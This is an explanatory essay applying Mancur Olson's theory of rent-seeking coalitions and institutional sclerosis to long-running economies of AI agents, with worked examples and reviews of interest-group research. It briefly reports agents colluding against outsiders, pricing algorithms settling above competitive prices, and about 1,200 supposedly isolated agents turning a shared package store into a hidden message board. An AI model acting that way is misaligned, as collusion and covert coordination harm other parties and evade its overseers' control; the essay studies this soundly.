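# Would long-running economies of AI agents accumulate rent-seeking coalitions and stagnate?

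## What an economy of AI agents is and what the question asks

An economy of AI agents is a population of AI systems that exchange, bargain over or compete for resources under shared rules. Such populations are new, and most have been small or short-lived. The question of how they would change over time comes from an older debate about human societies. In 1982 the American economist Mancur Olson argued that stable countries slowly fill with organised groups that fight over existing wealth, and that these groups make the economy slower to change. His argument depends on incentives and assumes little about human psychology, so it may also apply to AI agents that trade with one another for years.

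### Agents, principals and memory

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and communicating. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to book a holiday searches, compares options, writes to hotels and pays. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, liken the objectives that designers give such systems to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation. As a result, nobody can be sure what it is optimising. An agent that joins a group against outsiders may therefore be serving its principal, or it may be pursuing something its principal never asked for.

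A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Persistent memory, the records an agent keeps from one task or encounter to the next, has to come from the software around it. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a simple version from the AI Village, a public project in which agents built on different companies' models work together in a group chat. About every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The note is added to the end of a running text that the agent sees in its next session, and when the text grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. This can lose useful information. For example, an agent occasionally drops the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

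Memory matters here because a deal can't bind agents if neither side can recall it. For the same reason, turnover here means only the rate at which agents with no memory of the past replace existing ones. Replacing an agent with a newer model that inherits its notes does not count as turnover.

### Twelve agents and one computer

Suppose twelve companies each send a coding agent to work on one shared computer. The agents can write code elsewhere, but they can run and test it only on this machine, one agent at a time. Each has a deadline and a stock of credits, and hides from the others how much time and credit it has left. Before every round, each agent declares which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and what it bids. The agents may then exchange private messages before voting on an order, which a scheduler carries out. When the task ends, they write notes for themselves and start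 the next one. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with roughly this set-up, apart from the twelve owners.

Now suppose four of the agents get a rule passed that only agents with ten finished tasks may book the four morning hours, and only those four qualify. They pay the machine's operator 10 credits an hour, which covers the cost of supplying it, and resell the hours to the other eight agents at 35 credits an hour. The extra 25 credits are a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, usually earned because something restricts competition. The rent comes to 100 credits a morning.

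Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain or keep a rent instead of producing something. If the four agents use 60 credits' worth of computing every day on messages and arguments to defend their rule, they still come out 40 credits ahead. But the twelve agents as a group lose 60 credits' worth of computing that could have written code, because the 100 credits only move from some agents to others. Ordinary bidding is not rent-seeking, because an agent that offers 35 credits to meet a deadline an hour away is buying computing time it will use to produce something. Its bid also helps direct that time to where it is worth most.

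The four agents are a distributional coalition, Olson's term for a group organised to win its members a larger share of existing wealth at others' expense. Such a group is hard to hold together. All four agents benefit from the morning rule whether or not they helped defend it, so each does best by leaving the arguing to the other three. This is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that a group secures without helping to secure it. The usual remedy is a selective incentive, which is a reward only for members who contribute or a punishment only for those who don't. For example, the group might give the last choice of hours to any member that stayed silent in the debate.

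A coalition's incentives depend on its size. If a rule slows the machine equally for everyone, a group of four out of twelve bears a third of the damage, and the other eight bear the rest. A group of eleven would bear nearly all of it, so it has good reason not to slow the machine. Olson calls the larger kind an encompassing coalition, one whose members hold so large a share of the economy that they bear much of any damage they cause.

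Over time, another group reserves the evenings, a third secures a minimum slot for its members, and a fourth wins a veto over new software. Then the operator installs a second, faster machine. The best timetable changes immediately, but every existing rule gives some group a reason to delay the new one. Institutional sclerosis is this loss of an economy's ability to adapt, caused by the accumulation of distributional coalitions. Rigidity is the broader term for slow or absent adjustment of prices, wages, rules or positions, whatever the cause. A scheduler that somebody hard-coded in the first week and then forgot is also rigid, even though no coalition was involved.

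### What does not count as a distributional coalition

Agents can cooperate closely without taking anything from others. If three of the twelve pool their test results so that each needs less time on the machine, they finish sooner and the others get more free hours. Such a team is productive because its gain comes from new wealth. Real groups may well both pool results and defend the morning rule, so we need to establish whether a group leaves outsiders worse off than they would have been without it.

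A price cartel is more like a distributional coalition, and Olson counted organised cartels as one kind. But a cartel works only through prices and output, while a coalition can also try to change the rules on who may enter, who votes and who goes first. Prices can also rise together without any organisation. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms playing repeated games settled on prices above the competitive level. One explanation they report is that the algorithms explored too few alternatives, since forcing them to explore more brings prices back down. Economists still call this collusion, a broad term for coordination among agents that benefits them and either harms others or breaks the rules they were given. The term covers both a single rigged auction and a bloc that lasts for years.

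Identical agents are the hardest to distinguish from a bloc. If nine of the twelve run on the same model, all nine may bid high at nine in the morning and vote for the same order because their shared training makes them respond alike. A reasonable test is to have a supposed member and an outsider make the same request and see whether the others treat them differently, or to offer a member a better deal from outside and see whether it stays. Kumar and colleagues look for both signs when they classify what agents do: favouring one agent over another with a similar claim, and passing up a better option to honour a standing arrangement.

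### Kinds of agent economy

The shared computer is one of several kinds of agent economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies them along two dimensions. The first is origin. An economy is intentional if someone builds it on purpose, for instance as a safe place to experiment, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents. The second is how permeable its boundary with the human economy is, meaning how much events on either side affect the other.

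The shared computer is an intentional economy, and it is almost closed because its credits are worthless elsewhere. If the companies could buy credits with money, it would become permeable at once, and someone would be paying the 25-credit rent with real money. Emergent arrangements can be quite modest. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage what they shared. In a more ordinary example from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One gives way, receives payment in a virtual currency, and later spends it on a request that matters more to its user.

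Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable economy will emerge by accident, which in practice would mean agents taking part in the human economy. Nobody could close it alone, because its permeability results from many people's choices. Olson's coalitions would do real harm in a permeable economy, but it would be hard to tell who was behind them, since a bloc of agents might only be serving a human cartel. In a closed economy, any coalition has to come from the agents or from the designers' rules, but only play money is at stake.

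*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for when a population of agents counts as a society. It names four properties and gives a counter-example for each.

- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent must pursue its own or its user's interest, even against the others. Traders who all want profit qualify, although their aims are identical. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly write one program do not.
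- **Rules and governance.** Agents scattered across the open internet, with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes, are merely a crowd.
- **Autonomy.** Trading algorithms that execute fixed strategies form a society of the firms that run them.
- **Scale and complexity.** Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few, and chatbots that serve billions of people form no lasting relations with one another.

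Lee and colleagues judge that no existing system has all four. Coalitions can form without all of these, since three agents are enough to gang up on a fourth. But Olson's claim is about many groups accumulating over a long period, which seems to require both many agents and sustained relations among them.

### How large and how long, by late 2026

So far, researchers have mostly had to choose between size and duration. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an earlier simulation that put about 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, but for only four hours. AgentSociety, a simulated city, has over 10,000 agents. OASIS, a social media simulator, supports up to a million, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that not all of them are active all the time and that some of their actions don't involve a language model.

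The longer runs have few agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five parallel worlds of ten agents each continuously for 15 days, with persistent memory and binding votes. The AI Village has operated every weekday since 1 April 2025, and its later FAQ gives the working day as eight hours. It has grown from four agents to over 15, and agents rarely leave. Its organisers usually set a new goal each week, and most goals are collaborative or let each agent work separately, so the agents seldom have much to divide among themselves. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) documents one researcher's system of 18 agent roles over 306 days, up to 2 December 2026.

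Few agents have stayed active for long on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) counted 183,565 agents that had posted or commented by the end of July. Tens of thousands of them were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more. Lee and colleagues add that public posts do not reveal how far the human owners steer the agents. Agents with known and separate principals have met on a smaller scale at Edge Esmeralda (2026), a temporary village in California that offered every attendee a personal agent. The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents over four weeks, whose owners sent them 4,866 recorded messages, about 20 per agent.

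Agents trade with each other less than payment totals suggest. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request it makes. On one blockchain, the researchers found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days. About 85% of the payments were circular or stayed within clusters of linked accounts. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, and at most $20.3 million could be independent trade.

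Olson was writing about decades, and nothing described above lasts two years. Years may be the wrong unit for agents, which can strike more bargains in a day than a trade association does in a generation. If coalitions need a certain number of encounters to form, an agent economy could accumulate them in a month. But some relevant processes do not speed up. Principals still take days to notice that something is wrong, and developers release new models every few months. No observation yet settles which timescale matters, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds the public evidence on agents much stronger for bounded episodes than for obligations that run over weeks or months.

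### Three separate questions

Whether agent economies would stagnate in Olson's way is really three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that coalitions form on the shared computer, it would be enough to find deals between agents that outlast a single task and leave outsiders worse off.

Testing whether rent-seeking coalitions accumulate requires counting both those that form and those that dissolve over time. A population of agents might form a coalition every week and lose one just as often, through forgetting, turnover or quarrels, so the total would never rise.

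To test whether coalitions slow adaptation, we would need to introduce a shock, such as the arrival of the faster machine, and measure how long the timetable takes to change. We would also need to expose a second population without coalitions to the same shock, because agents might be slow to adjust for other reasons, such as a badly written scheduler or outdated notes.

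## Olson's argument from small groups to economic decline

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains when people who share an interest will act on it. His *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) uses that account to explain why economies slow down as they age. Nearly every step of the later book depends on the earlier one, so this section begins with a single group member deciding whether to contribute.

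### When one member pays for everyone

Economists used to assume that a group with a common interest would pursue it. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry restating his theory, Olson gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer can free ride on the dues that others pay to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes.

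Suppose five equal firms want a tax break worth $10,000 to them in total, and the campaign to win it costs $1,000. Each firm's share is $2,000, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. If the same $10,000 were split among 500 equal firms, each would get only $20, so none would pay the $1,000 alone, even though the group as a whole would gain $9,000. In general, a member who receives a fraction F of a group benefit V will pay the cost C alone only if F × V is greater than C. In this example F has to exceed one tenth, so a firm would come out ahead by paying alone only if the group had nine or fewer equal firms.

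Even the five firms will spend less on campaigning than would be best for them as a group. If a further campaign costing $3,000 would win them another $10,000, no single firm will pay for it, because its share of the gain is only $2,000. Two firms could split the cost and each make $500, but each would rather be one of the three that pay nothing. Olson called a group privileged if some member would pay alone, and intermediate if it needs an agreement but is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing. He thought it was indeterminate whether an intermediate group would act. In a latent group, such as the 500 firms, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and Olson expected no voluntary action.

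Whether a group acts depends on the relative size of its members as well as their number. If one of the 500 firms is large enough to collect 15% of the benefit, its share is $1,500 and it will pay the $1,000 itself, while the 499 smaller firms free ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it explained why large countries pay so much of the cost of military alliances.

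The example also holds the total benefit fixed. If the tax break were worth $2,000 to every firm however many there were, any one of the 500 would pay for the whole campaign itself. Olson knew this, and his theory depends on the assumption, which he treated as an empirical fact, that the things large groups want usually cost far more than they are worth to any one member.

Whether members welcome newcomers depends on what the group wants. A tax break can cover one more firm at no cost to the others, so a lobby usually wants more members to share the cost of lobbying. When a cartel keeps its price high, every sale by one firm is a sale lost to another, so its members want as few firms in the market as possible. But they need almost all of the remaining firms to join, since a single outsider can expand and take their customers. The bloc of agents that holds the morning hours on the shared computer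 is like a cartel, because a fifth member would leave fewer hours for the other four.

### Selective incentives

The 500 firms could pay for their campaign with dues of $2 each. A firm that refuses saves $2 and still gets its $20 if the campaign goes ahead, so the group needs a selective incentive worth more than $2 to each firm. Olson thought every large group that had lasted any length of time would turn out to have one.

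Trade unions make membership a condition of employment and use picket lines during strikes. American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurance companies. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance, and in some places lawyers must belong to one to practise.

Somebody still has to set up the incentive, and that work also benefits the group. A business that makes enough profit to fund a lobby will do so only if its owner is willing, and most owners keep the profit. Coercion needs a leader and some luck. Olson's favourite example was the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a famous American union leader, who worked in a Detroit warehouse with no union. When a large shipment of strawberries arrived on a hot day, Hoffa persuaded the other workers to strike, and the employer gave in before the fruit spoiled.

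Many groups never find a selective incentive to offer. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and can't make membership a condition of having a job. Consumers and taxpayers are too numerous and scattered to organise. Groups that already have money and standing find selective incentives more easily, which is why physicians usually organised before labourers did. The 1982 book starts from the resulting uneven pattern of organisation.

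### The nine implications

Research on economic growth had measured the contributions of capital, labour and technology. Olson complained that this was like tracing a river back to its streams and lakes without explaining the rain. Heckelman's *Explaining the rain*, a review of the research 25 years after Olson's book, summarises Olson's alternative by treating growth as a public good. Everyone benefits from faster growth, whether or not they worked for it, so few groups will work for it. Groups have a stronger incentive to seek redistribution to their own members, because they don't have to share those gains with outsiders.

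From this starting point, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* derives nine implications:

1. No country will organise all its interests equally, so none will reach the best outcome by having every group bargain with every other.
2. Stable societies with unchanged boundaries accumulate more collusive groups and organisations over time.
3. Small groups have more than their share of organising power. Their advantage shrinks in a stable society but never disappears.
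4. On balance, special-interest groups lower efficiency and total income and make politics more divisive.
5. Encompassing organisations have some reason to make their society richer, and to redistribute income with as little waste as possible.
6. Distributional coalitions decide more slowly than their members would alone, have crowded agendas, and fix prices more often than quantities.
7. They slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to new uses, and so reduce growth.
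8. Once they are large enough to succeed, they keep others out and try to limit differences in income and values among their members.
9. As they accumulate, regulation becomes more complex, government plays a larger role, and social evolution changes direction.

The first implication is an important test of Olson's argument, because he wrote that the argument was probably wrong if a country appeared in which every group was organised. If every group took part in bargaining, the losers from a wasteful rule could pay its supporters to drop it. Because the unemployed and consumers don't take part, organised groups can make deals with each other that leave those people worse off.

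### Why organisations pile up

Number 2 depends on a difference between how organisations begin and how they end. They begin slowly because even in a small group each member holds out for a smaller share of the cost, and a large group has to wait for a leader and an opportunity. Britain's first lasting modern trade union dates from 1851, almost a century after the start of the Industrial Revolution. American farmers had shared interests since the founding of the republic, but had no large, stable organisation until after the First World War.

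Once established, organisations rarely close. Their officers earn a living from them, and the selective incentives that keep members in work just as well after the original purpose has gone. Olson gives the examples of a union of horse-team drivers that goes on to represent truck drivers, and a veterans' association that outlives its original members by admitting veterans of later wars. He thought such organisations usually last until some upheaval destroys them.

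Slow formation alone would not produce Olson's result. Coalitions also have to be very hard to break up, or at least become harder to break up with age. Suppose a society gains two new coalitions every decade. If none ever dissolves, it has 20 after a century and 40 after two. But if a fifth of them dissolve every decade, the number levels off at about ten, because by then two dissolve each decade, as many as form.

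Olson included the phrase "unchanged boundaries" because a wider market can undo old coalitions without violence. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, an article for the magazine Resources, he describes how guilds in pre-industrial Europe lost their power once customers could buy from outside the town. When a national government took over economic policy at the same time, a town guild was too small to lobby it, and a larger lobby took time to build. Olson also made an exception for countries whose constitutions leave lobbies little to gain, and he thought Switzerland was one.

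### How much damage a coalition will accept

An organisation can make its members richer by helping the whole economy grow or by taking a larger share of what the economy already produces. Olson uses two short calculations to argue that nearly all organisations choose the larger share.

Let s be the share of the economy's earning capacity that belongs to the coalition's members. If the coalition spends C on making the economy more efficient and total income rises by G, its members receive about sG. They gain only if sG is greater than C, so each dollar spent has to produce more than 1/s dollars for society. Now let the coalition win a transfer T from everyone else, and let the side effects reduce total income by L. The members gain T and bear sL of the loss. They come out ahead as long as

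T − sL > 0, or L < T/s.

For a coalition with 1% of the economy, 1/s is 100. It will take $10 million from others as long as the damage to society stays below $1 billion, and it will spend money on growth only if each dollar returns more than $100 to the country. For a coalition with half the economy, 1/s is 2, so taking the same $10 million stops being worthwhile once the damage reaches $20 million. Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, stressed that s measures income, not membership, so a few very large firms may be more encompassing than a big union of low-paid workers.

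The four agents on the shared computer gain 40 credits a day from their morning rule, and for them 1/s is 3. If the rule also slowed the machine for all twelve agents, the four would keep it until the slowdown cost the twelve a total of 120 credits a day. A group of eleven gaining the same 40 credits would drop the rule once that total reached about 44.

The condition gives the most damage a coalition would accept, which may be far more than the damage it actually does. It is therefore consistent with earlier estimates, by economists following Arnold Harberger, that monopolies and tariffs cost only a small part of national income. The condition assumes that the loss falls on everyone in proportion to income and that the coalition's leaders can estimate that loss.

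The damage comes from changed incentives. When a lobby wins a subsidy for an industry, capital and workers move in until returns there are no better than elsewhere. The extra resources now produce less than they did before, and this waste continues even though the original firms gain little beyond the profits they made while the newcomers were arriving. If the lobby also keeps newcomers out, as a cartel must, its members keep their gain, and customers continue to face higher prices and a smaller supply.

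A society with many such coalitions can leave all of them worse off. Suppose 100 coalitions each have 1% of an economy, and each has a rule that transfers 1 unit to its members from the rest and destroys 10 units. The transfers cancel out, because every coalition receives 1 unit and pays 1 to the others. Together, the rules destroy 1,000 units, or 10 per coalition. But a coalition that gave up its own rule would lose 1 unit and save only 0.1, its share of the 10 units destroyed. They would all gain by scrapping every rule, but that requires an agreement among 100 parties, each of which would do best by keeping its own rule while the other 99 gave up theirs.

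Some coalitions promote efficiency incidentally, because another group's privilege hurts them unusually badly. Olson mentions farmers who lobby against a tariff on farm machinery and car makers who limit the protection of steel. He thought such cases too rare to change the overall effect of coalitions, since the people who suffer from a privilege are mostly unorganised.

### What rivals spend on the prize

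Olson's formula covers the side effects of a transfer but not the effort of fighting for it. The American economist Gordon Tullock had pointed out in 1967 that economists were leaving out this effort when they measured the harm done by monopolies.

In a Tullock contest, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth R. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one rival spends x and all the rivals together spend X, that rival's expected profit is Rx/X − x. Spending another dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it keeps spending until the expected gain from another dollar, R(X − x)/X², falls to $1. Since the rivals are equal, X = nx, so each spends (n − 1)R/n² and total spending is (n − 1)R/n.

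With a prize of 100 and two rivals, each spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize, and each can expect a profit of 25. With ten rivals, each spends only 9, but the total rises to 90 and each rival's expected profit falls to 1. As more rivals join, the total approaches 100 but never reaches it.

Society loses this money if the rivals spend it on computing time to write arguments, because that time can't be used for anything else. A fee paid to the machine's operator only changes hands, although it may encourage the operator to create more privileges to sell.

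The contest model gives a second reason to care about the accumulation of coalitions, because each additional group competing for the same privilege raises the share of the privilege's value that the groups spend on competing. But their total spending never exceeds the value of the prize, whereas Olson's coalition with 1% of the economy would accept damage worth 100 times its prize. So if coalitions cause national decline, they do it mainly by distorting production and blocking change, and adding up lobbying budgets would miss most of the harm.

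### Large coalitions and their branches

Sweden looked like a counterexample to Olson's theory because it had stayed out of the Second World War, kept its lobbies and still grew well afterwards. Olson answered that its unions and employers' organisations were encompassing, meaning that each represented so much of the society that it had some incentive to make the whole country prosperous. According to Econlib's biography of Olson, practically all of Sweden's unionised manual workers belonged to one large labour organisation, and the employers' organisations were inclusive too.

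In 1986 Olson warned against merging a society's lobbies into a few giant ones, after thinking further about whether such bodies would hold together. Suppose one union represents every worker in a country, and car makers have an exceptionally good year. The union as a whole should want equal pay for equal skill across industries, because total output is highest when workers can move to wherever they produce most. But the car workers would do better with a special, higher wage, because they would get all of the extra pay and bear only a small part of the resulting loss.

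The car workers can get their way without a majority if they control the supply of labour in one industry or have the votes that a candidate for the union's leadership needs. Olson reports the Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck's view that small sections of Sweden's encompassing organisations had recently dictated their policies. The national labour federation, for example, had backed subsidies for failing shipyards, which did not benefit Swedish labour as a whole. Banning rival unions wouldn't prevent this, because members can form a lobby inside the one union that remains.

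Large political parties hold together better under winner-take-all elections. A party for the car industry alone would lose, so its supporters have to stay in a broad coalition and compromise. On this account, such a rule makes a large coalition safe for the economy by ensuring that its parts gain nothing from acting alone.

### Slow decisions and blocked technology

Number 4 implies lower income but not necessarily slower growth. It would hold in an economy that is permanently 10% poorer than it might be but grows as fast as any other. Olson needs numbers 6 and 7 to get from waste to stagnation, and over time they matter more. An economy that grows at 1.5% a year instead of 2% is about 22% poorer after 50 years, and the gap keeps widening.

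Number 6 follows because a coalition's members have to bargain with each other before it can act. When a firm's costs change, its manager can change the price the same day. The members of a cartel first have to agree on a new price and on how much each will sell, and if the agreement needs everybody, any member can hold it up to get better terms. Other issues pile up in the meantime. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) attributes the preference for fixing prices to monitoring, since members can easily see whether a rival is charging less than the agreed price but can't easily tell how much it is producing. If a fixed price takes months to renegotiate, it stays wrong for months after conditions change.

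New technology makes this worse because it changes what the old bargain is worth to each member. A machine that halves the labour in a task makes the agreed wages, staffing levels and market shares obsolete at once, and some members benefit from delay because they will do worse under any new agreement. The coalition may also have kept out newcomers, who would otherwise be the most likely to bring in the machine. Unger and Van Waarden (1999) include this barrier to entry in their summary of Olson's case in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*. Olson used this institutional sclerosis to explain why Germany and Japan, whose organisations had been destroyed, grew faster than Britain after 1945.

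An economy can become rigid without rent-seeking coalitions, though. As evidence of Olson's continuing relevance, Marginal Revolution quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on the difficulty of building anything in America, even parklets, the small seating areas that replace parking spaces. In Klein's account, officials worried about fire safety, access for disabled people and lost revenue. Each concern made sense on its own, and nobody wanted the blame if something went wrong. Except perhaps for the lost revenue, none of these concerns involves defending a rent, so the story illustrates rigidity but is doubtful evidence of the sclerosis Olson described.

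### When voters block a new technology

The economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull showed that people may block new technology even if nobody has to organise. In *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), they tried to explain policies whose only apparent purpose is to prevent growth. Some people in their model have skills that are worth most when combined with resources that growth would draw away. A master weaver, for example, needs assistants who might leave to work on a new machine. If growth would make these skilled people poorer, they vote against it, and under some conditions they win.

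Suppose, as a simplified example, that 60 of 100 workers know the old technique and earn 12 each, while the other 40 assist them for 8 each. Total income is 1,040. With a new technique, the 40 would earn 15 each, and the 60, left without assistants, would fall to 8. Total income would rise to 1,080, but the workers would reject the new technique by 60 votes to 40. The winners would gain 280 and the losers would lose 240, so the winners could compensate them in full and still have 40 left over. Krusell and Ríos-Rull derived their result assuming that people can't trade votes for such compensation.

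Over time, fifteen of the experienced workers retire, and fifteen newcomers who never learned the old technique replace them. The workers now vote 55 to 45 to adopt the new technique. But the 55 who have learned it become a majority whose earnings depend on it, so they have the same reason to vote against a better one when it appears.

The full model in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996) produces a long cycle of this kind. People who gained from the last innovation have enough political influence to get the next one banned, so new technology comes into use only after they have left the economy.

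This differs from Olson's account in ways that matter for agents. The blocking majority needs no selective incentives, because voting takes almost no effort. Stagnation doesn't require the number of groups to grow. It also ends by itself when the incumbents leave, whereas Olson expected it to deepen until something broke up the coalitions. A population's resistance to new technology would therefore be weak evidence for Olson's account unless somebody also showed that organised groups caused the resistance.

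### The argument as five premises

Olson argued that a stable economy will accumulate coalitions and grow more slowly because of them, though he never claimed they were the only cause of slow growth. His argument requires five things to be true. The first three are needed for coalitions to form and seek rents, the fourth for them to accumulate, and the fifth for their accumulation to cause stagnation.

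1. **Separate and lasting interests.** Participants must want different shares of the same wealth, and the division must last long enough for a rule won today to pay off later. If one company owned all twelve agents on the shared computer, and each of them served its interests, a transfer from eight of them to the other four would gain it nothing.

2. **Ability to organise.** Some groups must be able to overcome free riding, through small numbers or selective incentives, while others can't. Both halves matter. If nobody could organise there would be no coalitions, and if organising were so cheap that everybody could, the losers from a bad rule would be able to bargain it away.

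3. **Something to capture.** There must be a price, rule or resource that a group can turn to its advantage, and a way to keep others from competing the gain away. An operator who sold every hour to the highest bidder, and whom no vote could overrule, would leave the four agents with no rule to win, although they could still try to rig the bids.

4. **Accumulation over time.** Coalitions must form faster than they dissolve, and keep doing so for long enough that their number becomes large. Olson relied on organisations outliving the people and purposes that created them.

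5. **Slower adaptation.** The coalitions must delay the economy's response to change, through slow bargaining or because they gain from things staying as they are. The delay also has to be longer than it would have been without them.

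## Do organised interests keep accumulating in stable societies?

Olson's theory predicts decline and not merely waste because its fourth premise is that coalitions form faster than they dissolve for a very long time. Researchers have seldom tested this premise directly. Most studies of the theory compare a society's age with its growth, and Heckelman found only a handful that examined whether older, more stable societies have more groups.

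### Counting groups across countries

Olson's own evidence came from the American states. He measured each state's age from its admission to the Union, or from the end of the Civil War for the former Confederate states, because Reconstruction had supposedly rebuilt their institutions. Older states had higher rates of union membership, as the premise implies. But membership is only an indirect measure of how many organised interests a state has, since a state with one large union can have the same share of workers in unions as a state with fifty small ones.

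Murrell (1984), in *An examination of the factors affecting the formation of interest groups*, compared countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and tested many possible reasons why some have more interest groups than others. Two of these correspond to Olson's idea of stability: the time since a country modernised, and a measure based on his claim that upheavals destroy groups. A longer time since modernisation was associated with more groups in every test, as were a larger population and more decentralised government. The measure of destruction had the expected sign but was statistically significant in only some tests. Murrell stayed agnostic about it but concluded that groups do gradually accumulate in developed democracies.

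The two measures count from different dates. In 1984 West Germany had been an industrial country for roughly a century, but the Nazi regime had fallen less than 40 years earlier. By the first measure it should have had many groups, like Britain, and by the second it should have had few. Olson's explanation of West Germany's fast post-war growth depends on the second measure. Murrell's firmest result is for the first, and that result may only reflect how long a country has had the specialised industries and professions that groups represent.

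If economic development creates new groups, their number will rise over time even if political stability has no effect. *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups* (Bischoff, 2003) reports that, in data from 21 OECD countries, the duration of political stability had no significant effect, while economic development had a significant positive one. Murrell had found nearly the reverse, with income mattering only in tests that left out every other factor. Such disagreements are unsurprising with so few countries, because many of the long-stable ones are also rich, and a different starting date for two or three of them could change the result.

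Panel data, which follow the same countries through several periods, come closer to testing what Olson claimed. *Determinants of Interest Group Formation* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) used a panel and found that stability appears to contribute to group formation, as do socioeconomic development, the political system, and a nation's size and diversity. This is the best result for Olson among the direct tests, although stability is one of five apparent causes.

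Even a clear effect of stability on the number of interest groups wouldn't show that groups keep accumulating. A stable society would have more groups than one that had just been through a revolution, whether its groups kept multiplying forever or stopped after 40 years.

### Two rates and a ceiling

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what separates these two societies. Suppose b new groups form each year and a fraction d of the existing groups dissolves. If there are N groups, the number changes by b − dN in a year. It stops growing when dN equals b, so it settles at

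N = b/d.

If four groups form each year (b = 4) and 5% of existing groups dissolve each year (d = 0.05), the number of groups settles at 80. The table shows what happens at other dissolution rates when a society starts with no groups and still gains four a year.

| Fraction dissolving each year (d) | Groups after 20 years | Groups after 100 years | Number settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 400 | No limit |
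| 0.001 | 79 | 381 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 254 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80 | 80 |

Groups keep accumulating forever only if d is zero or the rate of formation keeps rising. In practice, a d close to zero would be enough for Olson's argument, because nobody could distinguish the first two rows from a century of records. At 5% a year, however, the society has 74 of its eventual 80 groups after 50 years, so accumulation is almost over. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, with a week or a thousand encounters in place of a year, and d would then depend partly on how often agents are replaced or lose their notes.

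Records of individual organisations give a rough idea of d. Unger and Van Waarden report that Americans founded between 210 and 279 national trade associations in every five-year period from 1945 to 1979, or about 48 a year. They also cite an estimate that the number of these associations stops growing at about 1,400. If it was at that level throughout, about 48 associations must have disappeared each year, which makes d roughly 0.034 and the average life of an association 29 years. The calculation is rough, but 29 years is far from the near-permanence that Olson expected.

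Trade unions fit his prediction even less well, because the number of unions fell. It peaked in 1920 in Britain, 1931 in Sweden and 1932 in the Netherlands. By 1985 it had fallen to a quarter of its peak in Britain, 37% in Sweden and 68% in the Netherlands. All three countries had avoided revolution, and Sweden had also avoided war.

Between 1892 and 1985, more than 350 Swedish unions disappeared through mergers and only 25 dissolved, while the average union grew from about 600 members to about 46,000. The number of unions therefore fell, but workers remained organised. By Olson's arithmetic, merging two equal unions halves the damage to society they will accept for each dollar they win. The Swedish record contradicts his second implication, that stable societies accumulate more organisations over time, but fits what he wrote about encompassing organisations.

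Unger and Van Waarden also question whether upheaval makes interest groups start accumulating afresh. In a study of business associations in nine countries, those in West Germany and Austria were on average 67 and 64 years old in 1985, compared with 54 in Sweden and 49 in Canada. If the Nazi regime and defeat had cleared away the old associations, the German and Austrian ones should have been among the youngest. But the ages include the years of any direct predecessor, so an association that the Nazis dissolved and its former members refounded in 1946 counts as pre-war. The figures therefore show that the same interests organised again, but not that they kept their influence in between.

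War even created associations, because governments wanted organised industries to help them mobilise the economy. Americans founded 96 trade associations in 1910–14 and 173 in 1915–19, and the numbers rose more steeply in Canada and the Netherlands. If upheavals create groups as well as destroy them, that may help explain why Murrell's measure of destruction gave such mixed results.

### Crowding among lobbies

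The political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery argue in *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation* that the environment in which lobbies operate limits their number much more than the decisions of individual members do. They borrowed from population biology the idea that a habitat can support only so many animals of one kind. They think the b/d model is wrong to treat a group as equally likely to dissolve whether it has 500 rivals or none.

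Lobbies for similar interests compete for the same members, money and attention. This crowding could limit the number of lobbies by keeping new ones from forming, because a new group has less to offer when others already cover its subject. A widget maker that already belongs to a chamber of commerce, a manufacturers' association and a widget producers' league gains little from joining an association of left-handed widget producers. Crowding could also force older groups to close, if newer and more specialised ones take their members.

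To add crowding to the model, suppose the fraction of groups that dissolves each year is 0.05 plus 0.0006 for every group that exists. With four new groups a year, the number of groups settles at 50, because 8% of 50 is four. If the economy grows until eight groups form each year, the number rises to about 81. Without crowding, it would have doubled from 80 to 160. So a larger economy should have more groups, but fewer in proportion to its size.

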